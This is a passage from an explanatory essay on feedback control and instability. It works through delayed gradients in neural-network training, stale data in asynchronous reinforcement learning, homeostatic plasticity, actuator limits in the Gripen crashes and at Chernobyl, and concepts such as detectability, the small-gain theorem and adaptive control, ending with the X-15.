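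An error in the model's growth rate has a similar effect. If the process doubles every 5.45 months instead of every six, as the model assumes, it grows 21-fold over the same delay instead of 16-fold. So predictive control avoids the deadline only for someone who can measure the state accurately and knows how fast it grows.

### Late gradients

Programmers train a neural network by adjusting its parameters, or weights, in small steps that reduce the loss, a measure of the network's errors. The gradient says how steeply the loss rises in each direction, and each step goes the other way. Near the bottom of a bowl-shaped loss, the gradient is the distance w from the bottom multiplied by the curvature h. If the system applies each gradient d updates late, a step of size η gives

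w(t + 1) = w(t) − ηh·w(t − d).

This is the shower equation in separate steps, with ηh as the correction strength. To find the limit, try a swing that keeps its size and turns through an angle θ at each step. One step changes w by 2·sin(θ/2) times the size of the swing, so ηh must equal that. The push also has to arrive at the matching point of the cycle, which requires (d + ½)θ = π/2. The largest safe value of ηh is therefore

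2·sin(π/(2(2d + 1))).

For gradient descent to remain stable, the learning rate η times the curvature h must stay below 2 with no delay, 1 when gradients are one update late, and about 0.15 when they are ten updates late. When the delay d is long, the condition approaches ηh·(d + ½) < π/2, the same rule as for the tap.

In *PipeMare*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2019) derived this formula and checked it in simulations. With a curvature of 1, a step size of 0.2 and a delay of ten updates, which is just above the limit, the weight quickly diverged. The formula also matched the boundary of divergence in a regression problem with 12 dimensions. To prevent divergence, they reduced the step size in proportion to the delay, at least early in training. This slows learning, just as weakening the correction slows the bather.

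Engineers accept late gradients to keep expensive chips busy. A large language model doesn't fit on one chip, so they divide its layers into stages and pass data from one stage to the next, which is called pipeline parallelism. If all stages have to finish before any stage updates its weights, many chips spend time idle. An asynchronous pipeline lets the chips keep working, but the weights change between the computation of a gradient and its use.

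In the original version of this scheme, the delay grows with the number of stages. In *Mitigating Staleness in Asynchronous Pipeline Parallelism via Basis Rotation*, Jung, Shin and Lee (2026) found that training the same model became up to 5.81 times slower as they divided it into more stages, which they attribute to oscillation. Adam, the most common method for choosing step sizes, scales the step for each weight separately. This works well when the steepest directions of the loss line up with individual weights. When they don't, the weights swing back and forth across the steep direction, and a late gradient may point the wrong way by the time the system uses it. Jung and colleagues rotated the coordinates to line them up with the steepest directions. In tests with models of up to 3 billion parameters, this took up to 81.7% fewer training steps than the best other asynchronous method.

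A delay of one update can do a lot of harm, depending on the training method. In *One-Step Gradient Delay is Not a Barrier for Large-Scale Asynchronous Pipeline Parallel*, Zmushko, Petrov and colleagues (2026) trained a 360-million-parameter model with ten methods. The delay raised the final loss from 2.612 to 2.890 with AdamW, a variant of Adam, but only from 2.578 to 2.590 with Muon, a newer method. The loss rose less when the methods used more momentum, which means averaging each step with more of the previous ones. Zmushko and colleagues suggest that this averaging makes training depend less on any single outdated gradient.

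Another correction uses a simple forecast. At each step, it applies the late update twice and subtracts the update before it, which amounts to assuming that the latest change in the updates will continue. With AdamW, this reduced the loss from 2.890 to 2.640. A model with 10 billion parameters trained using Muon had a loss of 1.906 without delay, 1.911 with delay, and 1.906 with delay and the correction.

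Forecasting has a drawback here too. For plain gradient steps on the simple bowl, the same correction follows slow changes better but lowers the limit on ηh from 1 to 0.62, so it handles steep directions less well. The measured gains also varied by method, and two of the nine methods that Zmushko and colleagues compared with and without the correction did slightly worse with it. When they applied a similar correction to the raw gradients instead of the finished updates, training diverged.

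A constant delay was easier to handle than one that differed between stages. In the older scheme with 16 stages, even the best combination of settings tested did more than 0.03 worse than training without delay.

### Old data in reinforcement learning

Delay does more damage when a language model learns from its own answers. In this kind of reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, a program grades them, and the training system makes the better ones more likely. Writing answers takes longer than updating the model, so many systems let an older copy write while the newest copy learns. The newest copy therefore learns from answers it might no longer give.

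Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, measured how much of this a common method can take. GRPO, the method in the title, compares several answers to the same question and favours those that score above the group's average. They replaced the older copy after every S updates and varied S and the learning rate η, which sets the size of each step. For Llama models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, they recorded the number of updates before the reward collapsed:

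| Updates between copies, S | η = 10⁻⁶ | η = 5×10⁻⁷ | η = 2×10⁻⁷ | η = 10⁻⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 32 | 64 | stable | stable |
| 16 | 32 | 64 | 160 | stable |
| 32 | 32 | 64 | 160 | 320 |

In the table, the product Sη is at most 1.6×10⁻⁶ in every stable run and at least 3.2×10⁻⁶ in every collapsing run. Doubling the delay halves the largest safe learning rate, which is consistent with the condition kτ < π/2. Longer runs of the 3-billion-parameter model at S = 32 narrowed the boundary to between 2.56×10⁻⁶ and 3.2×10⁻⁶.

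However, these runs fail more like the growth equation than like the shower. Song and colleagues explain this with a simplified model in which outdated data push the weights further in the direction they have recently moved. When the average delay multiplied by the learning rate is large enough, the movement sustains itself, much as speed did when aτ was above 1. The weights then drift at a steady speed until the old answers no longer give useful guidance. Song and colleagues derive a limit on how large the effect of old data can be, but they assume, rather than prove, that this effect reinforces the movement.

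Steady drift would explain why the time to collapse depends only on the learning rate. It also means a lower learning rate can postpone a collapse without preventing it. At S = 32, cutting the rate tenfold delayed the collapse from update 32 to update 320. Cutting it by another fifth, to 8×10⁻⁸, kept the model stable for about 1,400 updates. Testing the first change for only 300 updates would have missed the collapse.

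The numbers in the table are neat partly because the measurement was coarse. Song and colleagues could only record a collapse when they replaced the older copy, so at S = 32 the earliest possible time was 32. Most settings had just one run, though three runs of the larger model at S = 32 gave identical times. A different model, Qwen3-8B, showed the same inverse relation with the learning rate but took twice as long to collapse.

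A run with a longer delay can look better early on. In one comparison in *Stale but Stable* (2026), the test score stayed at about 0.30 with a delay of one update. With a delay of eight, it rose to about 0.34 and then fell to about 0.14 by step 449. Longer delays don't always help early on, since *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) found that older data slowed early progress.

The gradients may show a warning sign of collapse. In *GAC* (2026), successive gradients consistently pointed in similar directions before a collapse, whereas in training without delay they were almost unrelated. Song and colleagues saw this too, but in runs near the stability boundary, which are the easiest to mistake for stable ones, the gradients looked normal until shortly before the reward dropped.

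Other teams have tried to correct the old data, usually by weighting each old answer according to how much more or less likely the current model is to write it than the old model was. The system can compute both probabilities because it has both copies of the model, which gives it far more information about its own delay than most controllers have. But in *Stable Asynchrony* (2026), a run with data ten updates old collapsed despite a strong version of this weighting, apparently because a few answers with very large weights dominated the updates.

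*COPC* (2026) adds a second correction, which adjusts the estimate of how good each step in an old answer was, because that estimate also depends on how the older copy would have continued. On a search task, training with both corrections stayed stable, while most of the other asynchronous methods collapsed late in training. The gains persisted with data 64 updates old, and training was 1.7 times as fast as in a version without delay. A method that accounts for what has changed can thus tolerate a delay this long, while Song and colleagues' uncorrected runs collapsed at S = 8 when the learning rate was high.

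### Fast learning and slow balance in the brain

The same problem arises in living brains. In Hebbian learning, a synapse, the connection between two neurons, strengthens when both neurons are active together. The stronger synapse makes joint activity more likely, which strengthens it further. Without an opposing process, activity would grow uncontrollably.

Brains counteract runaway changes in activity through processes known as homeostatic plasticity. In the best-known one, synaptic scaling, a neuron that has been too active for a long time weakens all its incoming excitatory synapses by about the same factor, and one that has been too quiet strengthens them. In experiments this takes hours or days, while Hebbian changes can occur within seconds or minutes. In *The temporal paradox of Hebbian learning and homeostatic plasticity*, Zenke, Gerstner and Ganguli (2017) argue that a process this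 slow cannot keep Hebbian learning stable.

Their argument doesn't need a pure delay. Suppose the correction responds to a running average y of the state, taken over a time T:

x' = ax − ky, y' = (x − y)/T.

Solutions of the form e^(st) satisfy Ts² + (1 − aT)s + (k − a) = 0, and they all decay only if the correction strength k is above a and the averaging time T is below 1/a. This limit on T is the same as before, and a stronger correction does not raise it. If runaway activity doubled every ten minutes, the average would have to cover less than about 14 minutes. A process that averages over a day would be too slow by a factor of 100.

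Simulations support this reasoning. In *Synaptic Plasticity in Neural Networks Needs Homeostasis with a Fast Rate Detector*, Zenke, Hennequin and Gerstner (2013) simulated networks of neurons with a learning rule based on experiments. The networks stayed stable only if the balancing process detected changes in activity within seconds to minutes. Many earlier models implicitly relied on such a fast process, although the scaling that experimenters observed was much slower.

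Zenke, Gerstner and Ganguli therefore propose that brains also have fast compensating processes. One candidate is heterosynaptic plasticity, in which strong activity in a neuron also changes synapses that weren't active, which can offset strengthening at other synapses. Another is inhibition, where some neurons quickly suppress the activity of others. The slow processes would still adjust the circuit over longer periods.

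A fast process can help even alongside a slow one. In *Distributed delays stabilize neural feedback systems*, Meyer, Shao and colleagues (2007) measured delays of 4 to 9 milliseconds in a loop between two regions of the bird midbrain, and simulated a pair of connected neurons. The pair settled slowly when all signals took 0.7 units of time. It settled faster when some signals took only 0.1, and fastest when all of them did, so mixing delays helped only because it introduced shorter ones.

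The strength of the paradox depends on how fast Hebbian learning would run away in a living animal, which is hard to infer from experiments on tissue slices. If the growth were slow or came in short bursts, a slower correction might be enough. In *The dialectic of Hebb and homeostasis* (2017), Gina Turrigiano, whose laboratory discovered synaptic scaling, listed the time scales of Hebbian and homeostatic plasticity among the field's unsolved puzzles.

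Later work from the same laboratory suggests that slow scaling has a different function, which is to make memories more specific. Wu, Ramos and colleagues (2021), in *Homeostatic synaptic scaling establishes the specificity of an associative memory*, taught rats to avoid the taste of saccharin. At first the rats avoided other new tastes as well, but over about 24 hours the aversion narrowed to saccharin. When the researchers blocked synaptic scaling, the rats still formed the memory, but it didn't narrow in this way.

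## Why does a correction that holds small disturbances fail for large ones?

In the linear equations so far, doubling the deviation doubles the correction, however large the deviation gets. Real actuators have limits, such as a boiler's maximum output or a valve's widest opening, so they can't keep increasing the correction in this way.

Let U be the largest correction that an actuator can apply. The growing process then follows

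x' = a·x + u, with u between −U and U.

At a deviation of U/a, the uncorrected growth rate is U, so the full correction only just cancels it. Beyond U/a, the deviation keeps growing whatever the controller does. A better sensor or a larger correction strength k doesn't help, because the actuator is already at its limit.

If a = 1 and U = 1, the limit is 1. Suppose the actuator applies its full correction from the start. A state that starts at 0.9 returns to zero after 2.3 units of time, while one that starts at 1.1 reaches 2 in that time and 11 after another 2.3 units.

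The region of attraction is the set of starting points from which the controlled system returns to rest. Here it runs from −U/a to U/a. Stein counted it among the basic facts of his subject that a controller of limited strength can stabilize an unstable process only locally. Designers must therefore check that the worst expected disturbance won't push the system outside the region, and limit the commands that operators can give.

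A steady push d in the direction of growth uses up part of the actuator's strength and lowers the limit to (U − d)/a. Delay also lowers the limit, because the deviation keeps growing before the correction takes effect. With a delay τ, the deviation must be below (U/a)·e^(−aτ) when the controller first reacts. Each additional delay equal to the time an uncorrected deviation takes to double therefore halves the largest deviation the controller can correct.

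Tests with small disturbances don't reveal the limit. With k = 3 in the example, the actuator reaches its maximum at a deviation of 1/3. Below that, the state returns exactly as it would with an actuator of unlimited strength.

### Actuators that move too slowly

An actuator can also be strong enough but too slow. Suppose that the correction starts at zero and can change by at most R per unit of time. If it builds up at full speed from the start, the state follows

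x(t) = (x₀ − R/a²)·e^(at) + (R/a²)·(1 + at),

where x₀ is the starting deviation. The state comes back only if x₀ is below R/a². Doubling the growth rate halves the limit set by strength, U/a, but quarters the limit set by speed.

If the actuator is still pushing the wrong way with strength u₀ when it starts to reverse, the limit falls further, to R/a² − u₀/a. This matters most in an oscillation, where the actuator has to reverse twice in every cycle.

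Aircraft steer with movable control surfaces on the wings and tail, which can move only up to a top speed. A surface can follow a regular swing only if the swing's size multiplied by its frequency does not exceed that speed. If the top speed is 10 units per second, the surface can follow a swing of size 1 at up to 10 radians per second, but a swing of size 5 at only up to 2 radians per second. As Stein pointed out, the speed limit reduces the bandwidth available for large movements.

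When a command requires a control surface to move faster than it can, the surface falls behind. After the command reverses, the surface keeps moving in the old direction until the two meet. If a sinusoidal command peaks at twice the surface's top speed, the surface reverses 38° late and covers 79% of the commanded distance. At four times the top speed, it reverses 67° late and covers 39%. Because this delay adds phase lag, a loop with a good phase margin for small movements can lose it for large ones. In Stein's simulation of the X-29 with rate limits, commands only slightly larger than those that reached the limit made the aircraft diverge.

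The Gripen, a Swedish fighter built by Saab, crashed twice because of such oscillations. It is unstable by design, and Stein put the growth rate of its instability at about half the X-29's. The first prototype crashed on landing in February 1989 after swinging violently from side to side. According to Aeroseum's *The Gripen*, investigators found that the pilot and the flight control system were opposing each other. The pilot is a second controller in the loop. If the aircraft responds late, the pilot may move the stick further, which makes the surfaces fall further behind. Engineers call the result pilot-induced oscillation.

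The second crash came in August 1993, when the same pilot was flying a display over Stockholm. According to SHK's *Rapport ML 1993:3* (1993), the official Swedish investigation, the pilot was coming out of a slow turn when he briefly pushed the stick fully to the right to level the wings. He then reversed it, but the aircraft rolled about 20° too far. As he corrected this, the nose rose unexpectedly and he pushed the stick forward. The aircraft began to sway in roll and pitch, and after two swings its nose rose very high and he ejected. About 15 people on the ground reported injuries, most minor. SHK blamed deficiencies in the control system for both crashes.

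Rundqwist and Ståhl-Gunnarsson (1996), two Saab engineers, wrote that such a fighter's control system typically provides a phase margin of 45°, and that a saturated rate limiter drastically reduces it. They proposed a way to compensate for the lag the limiter causes. FlightGlobal reported that new Gripen software contained 11 filters, which limit stick movements when the control surfaces approach their top speed. These filters keep the commands within what the surfaces can follow.

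### Growth that speeds up

In some processes, the growth rate itself rises with the state. The simplest case is x' = x², in which the growth rate equals x. Adding a proportional correction with k = 2, which many writers call linear damping, gives

x' = x² − 2x.

Close to zero, x² is much smaller than 2x, so the state shrinks at a relative rate of almost 2 per unit of time. At x = 2 the two terms balance, and above 2 the growth term is larger. A state that starts at 1.9 falls to 0.97 after 1.5 units of time and to 0.09 after 3. A state that starts at 2.1 climbs to 3.1 after 1 unit and to 46 after 1.5, and the solution reaches infinity at 1.52. In a real system, something outside the equation stops the growth before then.

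Above the threshold, the time to infinity is ½·ln(x₀/(x₀ − 2)). Without the correction it is 1/x₀.

| Start | Time to infinity without correction | With correction |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9 | 0.53 | returns to zero |
| 2.1 | 0.48 | 1.52 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.11 |

The correction prevents runaway completely below the threshold, delays it usefully just above the threshold, and has almost no effect further up. Doubling k moves the threshold from 2 to 4 but doesn't remove it. Adding a second correction that grows faster than x², such as −x³, would bring the state back to zero from any positive starting point, but only if the actuator had unlimited strength.

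The safe region can also disappear without any large disturbance. A steady push of 0.5 lowers the threshold from 2 to 1.71 and raises the resting point from 0 to 0.29. At a push of 1, the threshold and resting point meet, and any larger push makes the state run away from every starting point.

Unlike the saturating actuator, this process gives some warning. The deviation x shrinks at a rate of 2 − x, which is 1.9 when x is 0.1 but only 1.0 when x is 1. Someone who tested disturbances of several sizes would see recovery slow as they got larger and could estimate the size at which it stops.

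### Chernobyl

The other accident Stein discussed was the explosion of a nuclear reactor at Chernobyl on 26 April 1986. Water cooled the reactor and absorbed some of the neutrons that kept the chain reaction going. When a rise in power turned more of the water into steam, it absorbed fewer neutrons and the reaction sped up. At full power, 3,200 megawatts of heat, other effects normally outweighed this feedback, but at low power they didn't.

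Operators slowed the reaction by lowering neutron-absorbing control rods into the core. The equation x' = x² − 2x is a crude model of this, in which more power raises the growth rate and the rods can subtract only a limited amount from it.

The operators were testing whether a slowing turbine could briefly power the cooling pumps. Before the test, the reactor's power had dropped to 30 megawatts, and they had raised it to 200 by withdrawing most of the rods. The test began at 1:23:04. At 1:23:40 an operator pressed the emergency shutdown button, and within three seconds the power passed 530 megawatts and was climbing fast.

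Stein estimated from the recorded power that the growth rate was 1.5 to 2 per second, which means the power doubled every 0.35 to 0.46 seconds. The emergency rods took 18 seconds to insert fully, or about 40 to 50 doubling times. *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), a report by advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, attributes the slow insertion partly to the narrow channels the rods moved through, where water slowed them like the fluid in a damper.

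That report revised the agency's own 1986 account in the light of new Soviet evidence, and it contradicts several points in Stein's lecture.

| Stein | IAEA |
|---|---|
| The rules allowed sustained operation only above 700 megawatts. | No such rule existed, though it should have. |
| An operator's oversight let the power drop to 30 megawatts. | Later reports suggest no operator error as such. |
| The automatic shutdowns that operators had disabled would have saved the reactor. | One of them was never fully disabled. Another, which the procedures allowed operators to block, might have destroyed the reactor slightly earlier. |
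| Steam built up, and the automatic controller drove the rods in at full speed. | A Soviet commission found no rise in power before the operator pressed the button. |

A length of graphite hung below the absorbing part of each control rod and kept water out of the channel when operators raised the rod. The graphite was shorter than the core, so 1.25 metres of water remained beneath it when the rod was fully raised. As the rod started down, the graphite pushed this water out. Graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, so the reaction at the bottom of the core sped up before the absorbing part arrived. The emergency correction therefore began by pushing the wrong way, as the base of a balanced pole does. Engineers had discovered the effect in 1983, at the start-up of a similar reactor in Lithuania, but nobody fixed it.

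Withdrawing the rods had also made the process harder to control. With fewer rods in the core, steam had a stronger effect on the reaction, and the raised rods had further to travel before they could slow it. In the terms used above, withdrawing them both raised a and weakened the correction. The rules required the equivalent of at least 15 rods in the core, and a calculation after the accident put the actual figure at 8. The operators probably didn't know this, because the computer that calculated the figure was about 50 metres from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes to produce each result.

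The cause of the surge is still disputed. Nuclear Engineering International describes two views: either the slowing pumps caused it by letting the water at the bottom of the core boil, or the rods did. According to a critique of the IAEA report in the same magazine, the pumps' flow fell by only 10% in 36 seconds, and the automatic regulator coped with the change. The Soviet commission also found nothing that required anyone to intervene before the operator pressed the button, although it couldn't establish why the operator did so. This evidence favours the rods as the trigger. The IAEA calls their effect probably decisive, but still criticises the operators for running the test at 200 megawatts when they couldn't reach the planned 700.

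These changes don't affect Stein's broader point that the correction was too weak and too slow for the instability. After the accident, engineers developed an emergency system that inserts its rods in 2.5 seconds and added fixed absorbers that reduce the effect of steam.

### Swings that never settle

An unstable loop with a limited correction doesn't always run away. If the process also has a limit on how fast it can grow, the loop may oscillate forever within fixed bounds.

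Michael Mackey and Leon Glass published the best-known example in 1977, a model of how the body regulates its number of blood cells. After a loss of blood, new cells take days to appear. As Glass and Mackey (2009), in *Mackey-Glass equation*, explain, the concentration of cells x follows

x'(t) = β·x(t − τ)/(1 + x(t − τ)ⁿ) − γ·x(t).

The last term is the loss of cells, at rate γ. The first is production, which depends on the concentration one delay earlier. Production is low when there are very few cells, because the person is too ill to make many, and low again when there are too many. The number n sets how sharply production drops. *The impact on mathematics of the paper* (Walther, 2020) also gives a second equation from 1977, in which production only falls as the number of cells rises.

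With β = 2, γ = 1 and τ = 2, production and loss balance at a concentration of 1. Near that point, each unit of excess lowers later production by (n − 2)/2, so a larger n means a stronger correction. If n is between 2 and about 5, small disturbances die out. Above about 5, the correction is too strong for the delay and the swings grow. The swings stay bounded because production has a maximum and loss rises with concentration.

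In simulations by Glass and Mackey, as n rises from 7 to 7.75, a regular cycle gives way to one that repeats only after two swings, and at n = 8.79 it repeats only after four. At n = 9.65 the pattern is chaotic, meaning it never repeats and a tiny difference at the start eventually makes it unpredictable. At n = 9.7056 a regular cycle returns, this time with three swings. However, Glass and Mackey wrote in 2009 that nobody had yet proved that this equation is chaotic.

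In this model, the irregular swings arise without any outside disturbance, and a weaker correction would stop them. Someone who sees such swings in a controlled system may instead look for a disturbance and strengthen the correction against it. Mackey and Glass suggested that some illnesses arise when a change in the strength or delay of a healthy control loop makes it oscillate.

### Friction in the wrong place

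Friction can destabilise a system that depends on its spin, such as a spinning top. In 1952 the engineer Hans Ziegler found that friction can also destabilise a system that doesn't spin. He studied two rods, one standing on top of the other, held upright by springs at the joints. A force presses on the top end and always points along the upper rod.

Kirillov and Verhulst (2009), in *Paradoxes of dissipation-induced destabilization or who opened Whitney's umbrella?*, give the numbers. With all the constants of the rods and springs set to 1, the rods stay upright without friction as long as the force is below 2.086. With equal friction b at both joints, the limit becomes

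1.464 + b²/2.

A force of 1.8 is therefore safe without friction, but causes growing swings if b = 0.01. With b = 1 the limit is 1.96, so the same force is safe again. The sudden drop in the limit as soon as there is any friction is known as Ziegler's paradox.

The energy comes from the force. The force changes direction with the upper rod, so it can add energy over a full swing if the two rods move out of step in the right way. *A physical approach to dissipation-induced instabilities* (2018) explains that friction at the joints changes how the rods respond, which can let a smaller force add energy this way. *From rotating fluid masses and Ziegler's paradox to Pontryagin- and Krein spaces* (2019) reports that laboratory experiments have confirmed the effect.

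Where the friction acts can matter as much as its strength. Kirillov and Verhulst cite a 1933 result for a flexible rotating shaft, which becomes unstable above a speed of

ω·(1 + δ/ν),

where ω is the shaft's natural frequency, δ is the friction in its fixed supports and ν is the friction in the rotating part. If the two are equal, the shaft is stable up to 2ω. If the friction in the rotating part is ten times as large, the limit falls to 1.1ω. An engineer who wants to add damping to a system with an outside source of energy therefore has to know how the parts move together.

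### Correcting a process or shutting it down

A hard trip is a device that shuts a process down when a measurement crosses a set limit. It needs less information than continuous correction, which requires a steady supply of measurements and has to be applied in the right direction and at a suitable strength. A trip only needs to detect whether the limit has been crossed, which is one bit of information.

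A trip that removes the growth, rather than opposing it, is also not bound by the limit U/a. Switching off the amplifier, for example, silences a howling sound system however loud the howl is. But this works only if the process has a state in which it is safe without control. An unstable aircraft in flight has no such state, so if its controller fails, the pilot, as Stein put it, ejects or dies.

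The trip must also act early enough for the shutdown to work before damage begins. If the shutdown takes a time τ, damage begins at a deviation of X, and the deviation grows exponentially at a fixed rate a, the trip must act before the deviation reaches X·e^(−aτ). For a delay of two doubling times, that threshold is a quarter of X. If the growth rate rises, the threshold must be lower still. The Soviet commission on Chernobyl concluded that the power could rise so fast after someone pressed the emergency shutdown button that the automatic trips would come too late to prevent serious damage.

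A low limit makes false alarms more likely, and each one stops useful work, which gives operators a reason to bypass the trip. At Chernobyl they could bypass it with a piece of wire, and the procedures sometimes allowed this. After the accident, the plants introduced a two-key system.

The reactor's designers had preferred gradual correction to an abrupt stop. According to their documents, suddenly shutting down such a large power station would disrupt the electricity grid, so the system would lower the power in a controlled way in almost every emergency. The everyday control rods and the emergency rods moved at the same speed, and operators could switch a rod from one job to the other. Raising the rods to keep the reactor running therefore also weakened the emergency shutdown.

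A trip rarely operates, so a fault in it can also go unnoticed or seem unimportant. Many of the people responsible for the reactors believed that the conditions in which the rods' wrong-way effect mattered would never occur.

An operator can use continuous correction for ordinary disturbances and a trip for larger ones, with the trip set well inside the region of attraction. The two protect against different failures only if they don't share weaknesses. Stein gave the usual rule that voting equipment needs 2f + 1 channels to survive f failures, so that the working channels are still a majority. However, voting doesn't catch a design error that all the channels share. To reduce this risk, the Airbus A320 airliner uses two brands of processor, with software written by different teams in different programming languages.

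## Can a system be stabilised by a controller that cannot see inside it?

Backup channels can also fail together because none of their sensors responds to the part of the process that is growing. The smallest example of this has two independent parts:

x₁' = −x₁, x₂' = 0.5·x₂.

The variable x₁ decays by itself, and x₂ grows by itself. Suppose both start at 0.001 and the sensor reads only x₁. After 20 units of time, x₂ has reached 22, but the reading has fallen below a hundred-billionth, so someone watching it would think the process was getting calmer.

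Feedback from this reading cannot stabilise the system, even if the actuator can push on x₂. Suppose two runs have the same x₁, but x₂ starts at 0.001 in one and 0.002 in the other. Their readings are identical, so the controller sends both the same corrections. These shift both runs equally, so the gap between them keeps growing as e^(0.5t), and at most one run can come to rest, only by chance.

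A controller can stabilise a linear process without measuring its whole state if the process is detectable and stabilisable, at least before limits such as delay and saturation are considered. A process is detectable if its state tends to zero whenever the sensor reading and the correction both stay at zero. For example, suppose a process has two variables, x₁ and x₂, that don't affect each other, and x₂ is unstable. If the sensor reads only x₁, the process is not detectable, because x₂ can run away while the reading stays at exactly zero. A process is stabilisable if the actuator can influence every unstable mode. If the actuator pushed only on x₁, a controller couldn't stop x₂ from running away even if it measured x₂ perfectly.

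The sensor doesn't have to read the growing part directly. Suppose that x₂ has a small effect on x₁:

x₁' = −x₁ + c·x₂, x₂' = 0.5·x₂ + u.

The sensor still reads only x₁, and the controller applies u = −k·x₁. Both parts return to rest whenever kc is above 0.5. With c = 1, k = 1 is enough to do this without the controller calculating x₂.

With c = 0.001, however, k must be above 500. A constant sensor error of 0.01 then holds x₂ more than 10 away from zero. The process is detectable in both cases, but in the second its unstable mode produces too weak a signal for ordinary sensors.

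Engineers use the equations of a process to check whether it is detectable. Without the equations, steady readings are no evidence that a process is detectable, because the readings also stay steady when there is a hidden mode. Researchers who monitor signals inside a language model have the same problem with anything those signals don't capture.

### Bounds instead of a model

With suitable sensors and actuators, a designer can do without a full model of the system by bounding the unknown part. The small-gain theorem, which George Zames published in 1966, requires only a bound on that part's size.

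Here the gain of a part is the largest factor by which its output can exceed its input, taken over all possible inputs. Connect two stable parts with gains g₁ and g₂ in a loop, and let a disturbance of size d enter. The signal in the loop has some size e, which is at most d plus what comes back, g₁g₂·e. If g₁g₂ is below 1, then

e ≤ d/(1 − g₁g₂).

This is the same formula as for the sound system, but here it also covers parts that are nonlinear, delayed or changing over time. It holds for both positive and negative feedback. With gains of 0.5 and 1.6, the loop can magnify a disturbance at most fivefold.

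To use the theorem, a designer treats the unknown part of the process as one of the two parts. Take x' = x + u with u = −3x, so the growth rate a is 1 and the feedback gain k is 3. Suppose that the difference between the actuator's output and its command is an unknown but stable response to the command. The rest of the loop has a gain of k/(k − a), or 1.5, so the loop stays stable if the unknown response has a gain below 2/3. No larger bound would be safe, because an actuator that delivers two thirds too little reduces k from 3 to 1, which is only equal to the growth rate.

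An upper bound on the gain is hard to get from tests alone. The gain is at least the largest amplification seen in a thousand trials, but a rare input might produce more. Both parts must also be stable by themselves, so an unstable process needs a stabilising controller before the theorem applies.

Many loops that work also fail the theorem's test. For example, Black's telephone amplifier, with a gain of 1,000 and feedback of a tenth, has a product of 100. Checking each frequency separately makes the test less strict for linear parts. If the actuator in the example has a lag of 0.1, the difference between its output and the command has a gain of 1 at high frequencies, which is above 0.67. But the rest of the loop responds only weakly there, and the product does not exceed 0.25 at any frequency.

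Passivity replaces the bound on size with a bound on timing. A part is passive if it can never give out more energy than it has taken in, where energy is the running total of input times output. Masses, springs and friction are passive when the input is a force and the output is a velocity. Two passive parts in a negative feedback loop can only pass energy back and forth, and the motion dies away if they lose some. An engineer can therefore damp a bridge without knowing its mass or stiffness, by measuring the velocity at one point and pushing against the motion there as hard as they like.

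A controller that cannot see inside the system works only if its actuator responds in time. For linear parts, the output must never lead or trail the input by more than 90°. In *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (1985), Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues point out that models of physical systems become very inaccurate about timing at high frequencies, where designers typically know only a bound on the gain. A delay of τ alone makes the output trail the input by more than 90° for any oscillation with a cycle shorter than 4τ.

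### Which way the actuator pushes

A controller doesn't need to know the growth rate if it can keep raising its correction strength. In x' = (a − k)x, let k start at zero and grow at the rate k' = x². Multiplying the first equation by x gives x·x' = (a − k)k', and adding this up over time gives

x² = x₀² + 2ak − k².

With a = 1 and a starting state of 1, the state rises to 1.41 and then returns to zero, while k settles at 2.41. With a = 5, the state rises to 5.1 and k settles at 10.1. The same rule stabilises the system for any growth rate.

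The controller's design assumes that the actuator pushes in the expected direction. In x' = ax + bu, a controller designed for a positive b will drive the state away from its target if b is negative. According to *Adaptive Control*, a set of University of Illinois lecture notes, Stephen Morse conjectured in 1983 that no controller could stabilise this process unless its designer knew the sign of b. Roger Nussbaum disproved the conjecture the same year in *Some remarks on a conjecture in parameter adaptive control*.

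A simple controller of Nussbaum's kind uses

u = k²·cos(k)·x, k' = x².

As k grows, the cosine changes sign, so the correction pushes first one way and then the other, more strongly each time. Eventually a push in the right direction is strong enough to bring x to zero, and k stops growing. If a = 1 and x starts at 1, x first climbs to 2.3 when b = 1 and to 7.1 when b = −1.

Brogliato (1992) calls this violent early behaviour the main drawback of such schemes. Disturbances are also a problem. A steady outside push keeps x from settling at exactly zero, so k keeps growing. The controller then pushes the wrong way again, with more force than before.

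### What the good regulator theorem proves

The controller with k' = x² stabilises the process for any growth rate, and its final k shows only that the growth rate is below k. It is a counterexample to the claim that anything able to control a system must contain a predictive model of it. People often cite Roger Conant and Ross Ashby's 1970 paper, *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, as proof of that claim.

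The theorem concerns a simpler situation. A system is in one of several states, each with a certain probability, and a regulator chooses a response. The state and the response together determine the outcome. The best regulators make the outcome as predictable as possible by minimising its entropy. Conant and Ashby proved that the simplest of these regulators always gives the same response to the same state.

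The proof starts with a regulator that sometimes gives response A and sometimes B in the same state. If these lead to different outcomes, always choosing the one with the more common outcome makes the outcome more predictable. If they lead to the same outcome, the regulator can drop one without changing the outcome. This leaves a table with one response for each state, which Conant and Ashby call a model.

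This is a weak sense of "model". If a closed shutter keeps a room dark in any weather, a regulator that always leaves the shutter closed is optimal. Its table lists "closed" for every kind of weather, so it counts as a model of the weather. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, objected in 2021 that the theorem shows little more than that an optimal regulator needn't act at random. He proved a variant with a stronger conclusion. In it, the regulator must store what it has observed before it learns which of many goals to pursue, so it has to store the equivalent of a full set of probabilities for the system's states.

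The internal model principle, proved by Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham in 1976, is closer to the popular reading. To remove a persistent error completely, and keep doing so when the process changes slightly, a linear controller must contain a copy of whatever generates the disturbance. The running total in integral correction is such a copy for a constant push, while a steady hum requires an oscillator at the same frequency. But this copy is a model of the disturbance, and the controller can still contain little information about the process.

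### The X-15

An adaptive controller adjusts its own settings as it runs. *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (Annaswamy and Fradkov, 2021) traces the idea to the 1950s, when engineers wanted autopilots for aircraft whose behaviour changed greatly with speed and altitude. An early method, the MIT rule, moved each setting in the direction that reduced the squared error, much as gradient descent does in neural networks. The rule could make a system unstable if the settings changed too long after the error they responded to.

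The X-15 was a rocket aircraft that flew above most of the atmosphere and returned to dense air within minutes. According to NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971), the air pressure that makes control surfaces work ranged from almost nothing to 1,889 pounds per square foot on these flights. A correction strong enough for thin air could be far too strong in dense air. NASA therefore fitted one of the three X-15s with the MH-96, an adaptive controller made by Honeywell.

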